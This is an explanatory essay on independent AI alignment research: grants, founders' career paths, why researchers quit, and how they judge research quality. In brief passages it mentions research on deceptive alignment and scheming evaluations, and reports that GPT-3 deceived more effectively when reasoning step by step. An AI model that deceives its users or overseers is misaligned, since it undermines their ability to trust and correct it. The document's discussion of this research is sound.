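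He also had a lifelong attention problem. The best remedy he found was to pay graduate students the minimum wage to sit beside him while he worked. He spent about a fifth of those sessions talking through his research with them, so they partly filled the role of a colleague.

The LTFF gave Altair $8,000 in February 2023 to develop the optimisation framework. He had already spent a year on the problem without this grant, although he mentions feeling that a community would support him financially. He later founded Dovetail, a small group working on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. In December 2022, a funder would have struggled to identify him as a future founder, because he enjoyed the work and kept at it but had little evidence that others found it useful.

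Marius Hobbhahn's path was faster and is better documented. He was doing a PhD in Tübingen, Germany, and had a good record of posting on the AI Alignment Forum when the LTFF gave him $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside his PhD. Bergal and colleagues date the decision to February 2022, whereas the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* dates the award to July. In May 2022 he received another $50,000 to pilot a programme to encourage promising people to enter the field sooner.

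According to his website, Hobbhahn also joined MATS, where Hubinger mentored him on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. In 2023 he mentored seven students and founded Apollo Research, whose tests for scheming follow closely from the subject he studied at MATS.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund presents Apollo and several papers Hobbhahn co-wrote as outcomes of the $30,103 grant. The LTFF team that made the grant also runs this fund, so it has a reason to feature its best results. The grant probably gave Hobbhahn more time for safety research, but he also had a university position, a second grant and a mentor, so nobody can say how much the first grant contributed to Apollo.

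Soon after founding Apollo, Hobbhahn suggested in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that new groups start with two to five people working together on independent funding for about six months. They would continue if they got on well and found a good agenda, and disband if they didn't. He did not think they needed a great agenda at first, because they could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work and would develop their own ideas along the way. He saw independent research as a temporary solution for a small number of people. He admitted that founding Apollo had biased him.

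He also proposed that funders offer new groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or as much as $1.5 million in total. An average LTFF grant could pay for someone to become a credible founder, but a new group would soon need larger donors. As a regrantor on Manifund, Hobbhahn now offers $1,000 to $20,000 for small research projects, such as $3,000 for a master's student to spend three months building tests for AI models.

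He named two lines of research he would have funded with more than $500,000 for a year if he could. One was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that uses the geometry of the parameter settings that fit a model's data to explain how the model learns. Hoogland and his co-founders began planning Timaeus in June 2023 and announced it that October.

Timaeus is a better example of a group growing out of a research programme than out of an individual grant. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* traces the idea to Hoogland's time as a fellow there, when Hubinger mentored him and he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. He has no known LTFF grant from before then.

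One of his co-founders, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, did have a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists $30,000 for him to do about a year and a half of independent research, with regular feedback from MIRI. He planned to study self-reference using category theory, which is far from what Timaeus does, and the group didn't exist until four years later, but the money may have helped keep him in the field. The fund also gave Liam Carroll $8,000 in February 2023 to explain singular learning theory to computer scientists, so small grants helped spread the subject before Timaeus had any staff.

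The founders were still unsure whether the theory would be useful for deep learning, which Hoogland (2024) listed as one of their main uncertainties in *Timaeus's First Four Months*. Timaeus started by hiring research assistants, with Hubinger as one of two advisers. It later sought a research lead, scientists and engineers to start in April 2025, offering $70,000 to $140,000 a year.

Some LTFF grants paid for founding an organisation. The fund awarded Jessica Rumbelow $195,000 in March 2023 for the first year of Leap Laboratories, mainly because of her research at MATS on strange words that made language models misbehave. It also approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to the public and to governments. Ladish had already worked on information security at several organisations, including Anthropic. Because both had track records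 before they applied, their grants provide little evidence about whether a period of independent work produces founders.

### Joining an existing laboratory or institute

Before his first grant in 2019, Alexander Turner worked through many maths textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong and asked readers what to study next. By then he had also devised attainable utility preservation, a way to limit an AI system's side effects. It penalises each action according to how much the action, compared with doing nothing, changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Seizing resources would increase that ability and breaking things would reduce it, so both would incur a large penalty.

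He had recently worked on this problem with DeepMind's safety team, according to the Long-Term Future Fund. He took a job at DeepMind more than four years later. The grants helped him in the years between, but people at DeepMind were interested in his work before he received any.

In 2021 the LTFF gave him another $30,000 to continue the work on side effects, and in 2022 it gave him $31,500 to supplement a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Bergal and colleagues also list a $30,000 grant from 2020 for research on why AI systems might seek power, though this may be the 2019 grant under a different description. In March 2023 the LTFF gave $115,411 to a team of five that he led, for research on steering vectors.

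By then, other people were receiving grants to work on Turner's ideas. Logan Smith received a renewal in September 2022 for shard theory, and in October David Udell received $100,000 to spend a year working with a group called Team Shard. So Turner was leading researchers about three and a half years after his first grant and a year before he joined Google DeepMind. Several separate grants had paid for something close to a small research group, without anyone having to set up an organisation.

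Habryka still had doubts about the research after the first grant, but he kept recommending more grants to Turner. He expected little from the theorems on power-seeking and wasn't very excited about shard theory. But Turner kept producing more insight than he had expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed he might be wrong. He ranked these grants among the best the fund had made in recent years. The case for funding Turner would have looked much weaker to a manager who funded only the directions they already believed in.

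In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for Turner for another year, but it had not yet paid the money when Habryka wrote about it. Turner started at Google DeepMind that November, so he may not have needed all of it. His leading role comes more from the agenda and the people he mentors than from his job title.

Joseph Bloom is a clearer case of someone who now directs a team. Before his $50,000 grant, he had trained a decision transformer on a simple task and found some of the internal circuits it used. A reference ranked him among the top three participants at ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety skills. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, thought the results might help with Wentworth's idea of "retargeting the search". The hope is to find the part of an AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal, then point it at a goal people have chosen.

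Larsen, who recommended the grant, nevertheless encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs, because he thought people usually do better research inside an organisation. Jobs were scarce and competition was strong, so the grant would let Bloom keep working on alignment if nobody hired him. He soon received more funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in a research update in May 2023. He later moved on from independent research to MATS and the UK AI Security Institute.

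### What the six careers have in common

Before their earliest documented grant, all six had done work that a stranger could judge. This was usually a series of public posts, though Bloom had experimental results and Turner had a new method. This pattern also reflects whom funders chose, so the work may not be what made them leaders. Public work helped people get grants but wasn't essential. In 2021 the LTFF gave Marc-Everin Carauleanu $2,491 to write about the evolution of altruism, although none of its managers knew him well and he had little record in AI safety.

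Most of them also received further support. Wentworth's three grants totaled $245,000, Turner and Hobbhahn each had at least two, and Byrnes moved to long-term funding at Astera. The five first grants with known sums total about $148,000, less than Wentworth's third grant alone. A small first grant let a funder see what someone could do, and larger commitments came later.

Most of these grantees had experienced readers or collaborators early on. The main exception is Altair, who had almost no research contacts in his first year. Some of the same people appear in several of the histories. Hubinger, for example, recommended one of Wentworth's grants, mentored Hobbhahn and Hoogland, and advised Timaeus. He may be good at spotting or developing future leaders, but in a field this small, a few well-connected people can also have a large effect on whose work gets noticed.

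Some of them also had research experience. Byrnes already had a PhD, and Turner and Hobbhahn were working on theirs. All three had learned to carry out a long project before they relied on grants to fund one, though the subject was new to Byrnes.

Tegan McCaslin's early career shows that these patterns don't guarantee the same outcome. McCaslin worked independently on AI forecasting and strategy, had good references, and received three LTFF grants worth about $150,000 between 2019 and 2021. Senior researchers had read some of her drafts. Yet when Daniel Eth recommended the third grant, he thought her research deserved more attention and that many people who would find it useful didn't know about it. He suggested that she share more unfinished work in public, as Wentworth, Byrnes and Turner had done from early on. That may be an important difference, but surely other people posted just as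 often and never found an audience.

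## Why do other independent researchers stall or leave?

Richard Möhn tried for four years to become an alignment researcher, had funding for nine months of that time, and gave up in March 2020. People who stop seldom publish an explanation, but Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) includes a dated timeline, a list of his own mistakes and a diagram of what independent research requires. He wrote that people had treated him well and that nobody except him should have done anything differently.

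### Richard Möhn's four years

In April 2016 Möhn became a research student at Kagoshima University. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and knew more about building software than about maths or machine learning. He wrote a paper-length set of questions about interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error, and spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship in alignment. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He began one programming project mainly to persuade a charity in the field to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit. It turned him down, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

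Then Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which would come to about $45,000. He had to cover his own social insurance and save for periods without income out of that money, and he also had to do his own accounts. He wrote a program that answers a question by splitting it into smaller ones, drew up 23 possible research projects, and chose one about AI systems whose human overseers make mistakes. He also studied the basics of machine learning for the third time.

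Möhn thought his results "weren't obviously good enough" for Christiano to keep paying him. The LTFF and a fund run by the EA Foundation both rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on a research project, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find money to live on from March to May, when the camp took place.

Möhn's diagram connects these troubles. Funding gives a researcher time to study, and study builds the knowledge that makes results more likely, but funders want to see results before they pay. Money and time also let a researcher travel to conferences and summer schools, where they meet people who may later vouch for them to a funder. When a reader asked how relationships lead to results, Möhn listed joint work, feedback, mentoring, moral support, quick answers from experts and the use of a university's computers.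 A researcher with savings can start at almost any point in these cycles, but one without savings has to persuade a funder with whatever they produced unpaid.

Living in Kagoshima made Möhn's work harder because he rarely met other alignment researchers, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. He had missed the best events and felt he couldn't afford the next best ones.

He kept changing his mind about what had gone wrong. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably aiming for results and a job from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning. By December he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, because each change of topic had made him start over. He also thought that perhaps he should have worked on programming languages, which already interested him, instead of the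 subject that seemed most relevant. These explanations imply different advice, and he had no way to test any of them.

The replies added other reasons. Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing new researchers about how to support them, asked what would have helped. Möhn wished that in early 2016 he had found a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call, who would have told him to study for a year or two before attempting research. He would probably have continued with more funding, especially alongside a partner who knew the maths. Linsefors guessed that most people in his position would also quit after a few years unless the field supported them better. Another reader thought he should have spent a year or two as a machine learning engineer anywhere, then moved to a safety team. Möhn agreed, and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea.

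One commenter replied with a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* about how people explain business success with clear causes and ignore luck. The same caution applies to explaining failure. Byrnes also started outside the field with a single donor's money, yet he found longer-term funding. His written record was stronger than Möhn's, but Möhn's attempt might also have ended differently with another donor or in another year.

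### Grants that end before the results arrive

Möhn had to study, choose a problem and produce something convincing within nine months of funding. Many individual grants last only six months, and grantees have to apply for the next one well before the current one ends to avoid a gap in income. The table shows how early they have to apply when the grant lasts 26 weeks.

| Wait after applying | Latest week to apply |
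|---|---|
| 29 days (LTFF median, January 2022 to April 2023) | 22 |
| 54 days (LTFF mean over its whole history) | 18 |
| About 10 weeks (one rejected LTFF applicant) | 16 |
| About 4 months (longest wait in Lightcone Commons' first round) | 9 |

The LTFF waits are only for a decision, so payment would take longer. In the worst case, someone would have about two months of work to show. Lightcone Commons' budgets for immediate grants may spare some people this, but beginners are unlikely to be among the first chosen. In a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, the applicant who waited ten weeks said the fund asked no questions and gave no feedback with the rejection.

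Renewals were already a concern in December 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held a public question session. One participant had noticed few second or third grants to individuals, and worried that people would return to safer jobs once their money ran out. Adam Gleave, a fund manager, answered that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the person was making strong progress and independence was still the best option for them, but he expected that most grants would not be renewed, since many paid for a career change or a one-off project. The standard for a second grant also tended to be higher. The fund deliberately backed people who might fail, and it didn't want to keep paying once a project clearly wasn't working.

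Habryka was also worried, and said the managers had no great solution. He wanted to get better at predicting which projects other funders would support for the long term, and to help projects get there. The LTFF later gave repeated grants to Wentworth, Turner and Smith, so the shortage the participant noticed may partly reflect how new most of the grants were in 2020. But all three had something to show early. A funder can reasonably set a higher bar after six months, but this puts anyone whose research needs two years before a stranger can judge it at a disadvantage.

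Applying also uses up research time. Möhn sometimes needed a week for one application, which distracted him badly from his work. Experienced researchers lose time this way too. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team, and that the events leading up to the closure, followed by grant and job applications, had taken much of his research time that year.

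*Stop applying and get to work* (March 2025) describes a newcomer's attempt to enter the field. For about seven months, the newcomer put most of their effort into applying for jobs and fellowships, and found the rejections discouraging. They came to feel that they were practising how to look competent instead of becoming competent, and began helping existing projects directly. One commenter partly disagreed, because application test tasks had improved their writing and brought useful feedback. Only applicants who get past the first round receive that benefit.

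People who help for free need money from somewhere else. Another commenter had worked full-time on reducing AI risk for five years without a salary, and had used up most of their savings. Others replied that people with children, debts or no family support can't do this, and one had seen people pressured to leave jobs or degrees to prove their commitment. So whether a researcher can get through a gap between grants depends heavily on personal wealth, which has little to do with research ability.

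A grant can also be too small for its purpose. Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate safety research, wound down in 2026. One of its founders spent most of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demonstrations, but none of the applications succeeded. The startup then received a $125,000 investment, which could not cover both computing and two Bay Area salaries for more than about six months. The founder concluded that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps someone trying without letting them succeed. This argument applies more strongly to a startup with large computing bills than to a person doing conceptual research, who mostly needs rent and food. But it fits Möhn's last months fairly well, when he had a place at the camp and could not pay for his time there.

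### Isolation and dropped projects

In 2023 an experienced data scientist wrote in the comments on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that they were "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues". In their previous job they had led a team and done hundreds of model training runs. They had since worked independently on alignment for about a year and a half, with a small LTFF grant to help with the move. Many organisations had rejected them, and they had applied for more grant money without much enthusiasm.

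Talking with people in the field doesn't seem to replace shared work for everyone. This person had been to three conferences and regularly talked to friends who worked in alignment, but they missed building something with other people. They were considering a part-time job in ordinary machine learning just to have a team again.

Low mood is harder to attribute to working alone. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout, 68% had trouble switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and the post gives no separate figures for independent researchers. The post also describes burnout at Constellation, a shared workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area where people could spend all day with others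 in the field. Some still felt isolated, while others found it hard to get away from the subject at lunch, at home or at parties. So having colleagues nearby doesn't prevent burnout, although it may prevent the frustration the data scientist described.

A reader of the post suspected that short-term funding was driving people out, as temporary contracts do in academia, and proposed surveying newcomers about it. A survey would be a cheap way to learn whether independent grantees leave more often than employees do.

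Repeated rejection can also damage researchers' confidence in their own judgement. Another researcher worked for a month or two on a tool to map arguments around AI policy, then stopped after the LTFF refused to fund it. Over several years they had put many dozens of hours, perhaps a few hundred, into projects that nobody took up. They still thought the tool was worth exploring but no longer trusted themselves to pick valuable projects. Möhn similarly could tell when a program worked but always doubted that his research was useful, and he lacked the feedback that might have resolved this doubt.

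The policy researcher did publish a partial summary, because it seemed hypocritical to abandon a tool meant to reduce unpublished work without publishing anything about it. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) also summarizes several projects that its author tried and quickly dropped during a sabbatical. Other work from the sabbatical succeeded, which may have made the failures easier to admit. Someone whose next grant depends on strong progress has less reason to publicize a dead end, and almost no reason to do so after leaving the field.

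Perfectionism can also keep researchers from showing their work. The Coordinal founder rarely thought anything was good enough to share, and kept adding features instead. A friend who finally tried the product couldn't work out how to use it. The founder later wished that six to ten months earlier they had produced results outsiders could easily understand. Unfinished and unpublished projects also worsen the funding problem, because they don't help with the next application.

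### Hobbhahn's argument about unused talent

The data scientist was replying to Hobbhahn, who argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that there were far more capable people than places for them, and that existing organisations could not grow quickly enough to employ them all. Apollo was hiring at the time, and Hobbhahn thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new groups. Training programmes were also turning away strong people. If he is right, some researchers stay independent only because nobody has a job for them.

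He guessed there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for each place. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure adds people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted he had no solid method, and some of his evidence was private. He didn't think independent work could absorb these people. People with families or established careers seldom accept the risk, and in his experience women were less willing than men to accept it, though he called this anecdotal.

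The argument rests partly on the assumption that alignment needs a far larger workforce. Hobbhahn put the field at 100 to 500 full-time people and compared alignment to the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers, and the Apollo programme, which had 400,000. Reaching that scale would take roughly a thousandfold increase. Over 15 years, that means growing tenfold every five years, but he preferred tenfold every two because he expected powerful AI sooner. A reader who doubts that alignment needs so many people can still accept that good applicants were going to waste, but has less reason to want many new organisations.

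A commenter who had asked several existing organisations why they didn't hire more people reported that growth was harder than it looked, because large groups are difficult to manage and slow to change direction, and one team's mistakes can hurt the reputation of the rest. Ben West still thought that most people able to found an organisation would achieve more as managers in an existing one. He pointed out that if large and small organisations grow at the same percentage rate, the large ones add more jobs. Hobbhahn replied that safety groups were hiring too slowly for this to work, and that someone with an unusual agenda might have nowhere to pursue it. Another reader noted that many people live in countries with no AI safety organisation, which was also Möhn's difficulty.

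Other commenters doubted that the unused people were a loss. Thomas Kwa noted that fewer than half of a recent MATS cohort had received funding for independent research, which he took as a sign that money was short. Vaidehi Agarwalla answered that independent research is extremely hard for junior people and suits few of them, so the low share wasn't necessarily bad. An organisation's lack of money to hire also proves little until someone shows that its work is good enough to expand. Kwa accepted the point about individuals and later softened his claim that funding was the bottleneck.

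Some people think that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and already get jobs. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and that even exceptional people achieve more with a team. The early doubts about Altair's and Turner's research support his first point.

One reader asked why salaries were so high if there were so many suitable applicants. Hobbhahn's two estimates suggest that organisations may compete hard for the few people who can contribute immediately, while a much larger group needs months of help that no employer wants to pay for. If so, the shortage is mainly of mentoring. Hobbhahn expected new organisations to create mentors, because many junior people could learn to teach and manage if given the chance.

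Ajeya Cotra said she was then the only person at Open Philanthropy focused mainly on technical safety grants, and she lacked time to assess all the plausible ones. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for giving young founders seed money than for helping them study or change careers, because such seed funding had often led to complications. As a result, someone could get enough support to prepare for the field but then find no employer.

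Conditions have changed since 2023. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) actively looks for founders, and most MATS alumni from before 2025 work in the field. This suggests that many of the trained people Hobbhahn worried about did find places, though not always immediately. Competition has also grown. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* said that one fellowship, fairly open to beginners in 2023, was accepting fewer than 2% of applicants by 2025. The increase in applications doesn't prove that there are more good applicants, but it does make a rejection weaker evidence about any one person.

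### When leaving is a good result

The data scientist later added to their comment that Hobbhahn's post had connected them with a good position. Their independent period had brought many rejections and produced no organisation, but it ended in the kind of job they wanted. Gleave had described this purpose of grants in the 2020 question session. Employers avoid risky hires, so a grant can give someone time to build a portfolio until an employer is willing to take them. A funder would therefore be wrong to count this person as a failed independent researcher.

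Möhn's case is less clear. He considered spending three months on machine learning and then applying for engineering jobs, but the pandemic had begun and he disliked financial risk, so he took a software job outside the field. Within a year he was coordinating applications for another AI Safety Camp. In a later comment, he referred to projects that "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, the charity that handled Robert Miles's grant. His research attempt failed, but he ended up doing administrative work that other grantees rely on. One person who replied to his farewell had given up on alignment around 2004, built a career in software, and returned in 2017 to do research as an unpaid hobby.

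A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* wished they had given up on AI safety earlier, and was glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They wanted the field to be blunter with people who were unlikely to succeed, though they weren't sure they would have believed such a warning.

Jay Bailey, a software engineer, needed most of 2023 to find work that suited him. He had applied to a wide range of MATS mentors, mainly to get in, and then spent much of his time there improving his maths, which would never be his strength. He and another fellow found within a day or two that GPT-3 deceived more effectively when it reasoned step by step. Their mentor asked them not to publish in case the result helped make models more capable. Apollo later demonstrated an improved version of the idea at an international summit.

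Bailey next tried interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a two-week trial for another MATS place, his teammate did most of the work, and Bailey gave up once they stopped working together. He realised the research didn't suit him, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do it, and a grant tied to one project can keep someone in the wrong field.

Bailey's project with Joseph Bloom was on decision transformers. After some difficulty, Bailey took over engineering tasks that Bloom would otherwise have done. To explain how he could be useful despite being slower at both research and engineering, Bailey gave an example in which Bloom is five times as productive as he is at research and twice as productive at engineering. A day of Bailey's engineering then saves Bloom half a day, in which Bloom can do two and a half times as much research as Bailey would do in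 a full day.

That autumn he looked for jobs testing AI models for dangerous abilities. He had left that field earlier because he doubted it would influence anyone, but governments and companies had since begun to take such tests seriously. Apollo turned him down late in its hiring process, and then the UK government's AI task force hired him. His rough plan had been to quit if he couldn't get a job in the field and funders turned him down twice.

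## How can someone working alone tell whether the research is good?

Jay Bailey's rule for quitting left the decision to employers and funders. That is a sensible way to make a career decision, but a researcher learns little from it about the quality of the research, because employers and funders respond late and usually don't give reasons. Richard Möhn doubted for years that his work was useful and never found out. In a research group, he would probably have heard somebody's opinion within weeks.

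### What students and employees have

A doctoral student or an employee has four main sources of correction, and each catches different mistakes.

| Source | What it can correct | Does someone working alone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or manager | A poor choice of problem, or staying with one too long | No, unless somebody agrees to act as one |
| Colleagues | Confused ideas, before much work has gone into them | Rarely |
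| Reviewers | Errors, unclear writing and missing earlier work | Only if they write for a journal or conference |
| Experiments | False claims about how AI models behave | Yes, if the question allows one and they can afford the computing |

The loss of colleagues is easy to underrate. Frances Lorenz, writing for AI Safety Support, points out that independent researchers miss the casual talk in which people mention a half-formed idea or a doubt over lunch. They can send out drafts, publish posts or arrange video calls, but each time they have to explain the background and wait for comments, and they seldom get to explore an idea together with someone else.

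AI Safety Support tried to replace some of this with online discussions, planned for about 90 minutes, in which someone briefly presented their work and then discussed it with the audience. The first one went well. One participant was "hungry for discussions" after too little contact with the field, while another couldn't spare the time to come regularly. Lorenz expected trouble recruiting knowledgeable people, who would provide most of the value and get less back. They would want some confidence that a project was good before giving up an evening to it, but the presenter was hoping to learn from them whether it was good.

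John Wentworth warns in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that independent researchers have to work out for themselves what to do and what to aim for, usually with no existing agenda to follow. He wrote the guide for people who would see that as a big advantage, which it is if they choose well.

### Why conceptual research is harder to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary science raises vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means, but further experiments or mathematics can settle many of them. In conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, and no later event shows who was right. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work,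 because disagreements in philosophy and politics last much longer than those in the experimental sciences. He was asking whether AI systems could take over alignment research, but a person working alone has the same difficulty.

Someone who studies a model's internal circuits, as Joseph Bloom did, can switch one off and see whether the model behaves differently. Alex Altair had no comparable test for his framework for optimisation. His inconclusive attempts to apply it elsewhere could have meant that the framework was poor or that he needed another six months. In mathematical work like Vanessa Kosoy's, a proof can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit any AI system people will build.

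An experiment can show that a steering method works on today's language models, but not whether it will matter for much more capable systems. *How do we know that good research is good* points out that nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so any claim that a piece of research will help to do so is a prediction. Empirical researchers therefore learn whether their claims are true but get little feedback on whether those claims are important, and conceptual researchers often get feedback on neither.

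Some conceptual questions become testable later. Carlsmith's examples include deceptive alignment, which researchers can now partly study in real models. But this came too late to help someone who had to apply for a second six-month grant in 2019.

### What a favourable opinion is worth

Without experiments, a researcher mostly depends on other people's opinions. Suppose, for example, that 20 in every 100 research directions are promising, and that a reviewer judges any direction correctly 70% of the time. The reviewer will approve 14 of the 20 promising directions and 24 of the 80 unpromising ones. Only 14 of those 38 approvals are correct, so one approval raises the chance that a direction is promising from 20% to 37%.

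Odds make it easier to combine several reviewers' judgements. The direction starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each independent favourable judgement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Three favourable judgements raise the odds to 0.25 × 2.33³, or about 3.2, which is a 76% chance. One unfavourable judgement lowers the original 20% chance to about 10%, so a single rejection is a poor reason to give up.

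These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three learned the subject from the same people and make exactly the same mistakes, the second and third reviews add nothing, and the chance stays at 37%. If they all repeat one shared opinion half the time and judge separately otherwise, three favourable judgements give a chance of about 44%, which is much closer to the figure for one reviewer than to the figure for three independent reviewers.

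Politeness also makes praise less informative. A friend who praises 90% of promising directions and 70% of the rest raises the chance only to 24%. The reviewers' accuracy matters even more:

| Reviewer's accuracy | Chance after one favourable judgement | After three independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 46% |
| 70% | 37% | 76% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |

The 70% may be too high. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which experts in natural language processing saw two research ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Choosing between two reasonable ideas may be harder than telling a promising direction from a hopeless one, and an expert who can't predict a benchmark score may still notice a bad argument. But these experts worked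 in an empirical field where they had seen many ideas succeed and fail, and judges of conceptual alignment research have had far less of that practice.

A language model trained for the task, with access to earlier papers, did better than the experts. It was right 64.4% of the time on the same kind of question, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Ordinary models did no better than guessing in 2025, though they have improved a lot since. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with training data from public benchmark rankings. An independent researcher could get a cheap and fairly unbiased opinion on an empirical idea from such a system, but conceptual research has no benchmark rankings to train it on.

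### Forum comments and conversations

Public comments worked well for Wentworth and Byrnes, but both had attracted good readers. The team behind the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, says online forums are fast but very uneven, and often lack deep expert review for all but the most popular work. A newcomer whose post gets no replies can't tell whether it was wrong, dull, badly explained or simply unlucky.

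Votes and praise are also less independent than they look. *How do we know that good research is good* compares the process to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. Researchers gain respect when others approve of their work, and their own approval then counts for more. The post describes this as perhaps the best system available without direct tests, as long as people keep forming their own judgements. The more they defer to each other, the less evidence a second or third favourable opinion adds to the first.

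A private conversation with a senior researcher allows follow-up questions, and they may say things they wouldn't post. Still, people tend to approach those who already think as they do, since criticism from anyone else is uncomfortable and takes more work to use. What the independent researcher asks also matters. Altair found it more informative to ask whether listeners could use his ideas than whether they could find a mistake.

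### Conference review

Conference reviewers are usually strangers, so their errors should overlap less with the author's. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, measured how often reviewers agree by sending 10% of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees without telling either. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about acceptance on 23% of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced about 35% disagreement. Roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

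A paper accepted by one committee had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a rejected paper, so acceptance is evidence that a paper meets the conference's standards. The committees agreed much less on which papers deserved special presentations. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues advise authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection.

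*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) found that authors judged their own papers' chances badly. The median author expected about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author had rated the rejected one higher about a third of the time. In 7.4% of comparisons, the author expected reviewers to be more likely to reject the paper the author thought was better. Co-authors also disagreed with each other about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers, so having colleagues wouldn't have settled which paper was better.

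Conference review has two further drawbacks for alignment work. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, half of a typical six-month grant. The Alignment Journal's team also thinks machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term improvements in AI abilities and too little on long-term understanding, so a conceptual paper may be rejected only because it doesn't suit the venue.

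### Grant decisions

Fund managers judge the applicant as well as the research, so their decisions don't reliably show whether the research is good. The LTFF sometimes funded people even though its managers doubted their research, as with Gabriel Mukobi and Alexander Turner. By one manager's account, most proposals that got serious consideration failed because the applicant seemed a poor fit for the project, so a rejected idea might still have been good.

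The verdict on a research plan can also depend on who evaluates it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, Adam Gleave said he tended to think it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people outside them.

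Applicants who were refused could seldom find out whether the idea was bad, they were the wrong person for it, or the fund was short of money. Managers had little time to explain, and their assessments might rest on private information. They also feared that applicants would change their plans too much because of a hasty opinion from someone with money to give. One LTFF manager wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant but didn't send it. The manager was sad about the general practice of withholding feedback but thought it was probably right.

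### Tests a researcher can set alone

Bart Bussmann used LTFF money for a two-month trial of independent alignment research. In each of several subfields, he looked for an open problem, worked on it for a week or two, and kept track of how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made. He wanted to know whether he liked the work and was suited to it, which areas were promising, and whether he could contribute anything.

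He loved the freedom and found it easier than expected to start contributing. Coding and running experiments also took less time than he expected, but deciding what to do next and writing up results took much longer. He concluded that he should have spent less time at the computer and more with pen and paper.

This was a well-designed, low-commitment way for Bussmann to test whether the life suited him. Trying several problems also kept him from settling on the first one by default. It was a weaker test of the research, because it relied on feelings of hope and progress, and a week or two favours problems that give quick results. Wentworth's work on abstraction might have looked hopeless after a fortnight. Bussmann also had the most trouble choosing the next step, where a supervisor would have helped most. He decided to continue, but another funder turned him down, and he signed up to deliver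 food while he waited for other answers.

A stricter test is to try to prove oneself wrong. tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* recommends a game in which the researcher designs a safe AI system and then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. It advises beginners to break about five proposals, then invent one or two of their own and break those too. It also advises them to work mostly on complete proposals, because someone who works on a single part can push the hard problem into another part without noticing.

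The weakness is that the same person does both the building and the breaking, so if they didn't question an assumption while building, they may not question it while breaking either. Another independent researcher imagined a team with an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no loyalty to the project, and sometimes asked GPT-4 to play these roles. This might well catch carelessness, but it seems less likely to catch a mistake that is already in the researcher's description of the project.

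Researchers can also buy an automated review. The Alignment Journal's team says one specialised AI service charges $30 to $50 per paper, which any grant could cover, and returns a report in about half an hour. The team also says people generally rate the service well above ordinary chatbots.

### The dispute over approval

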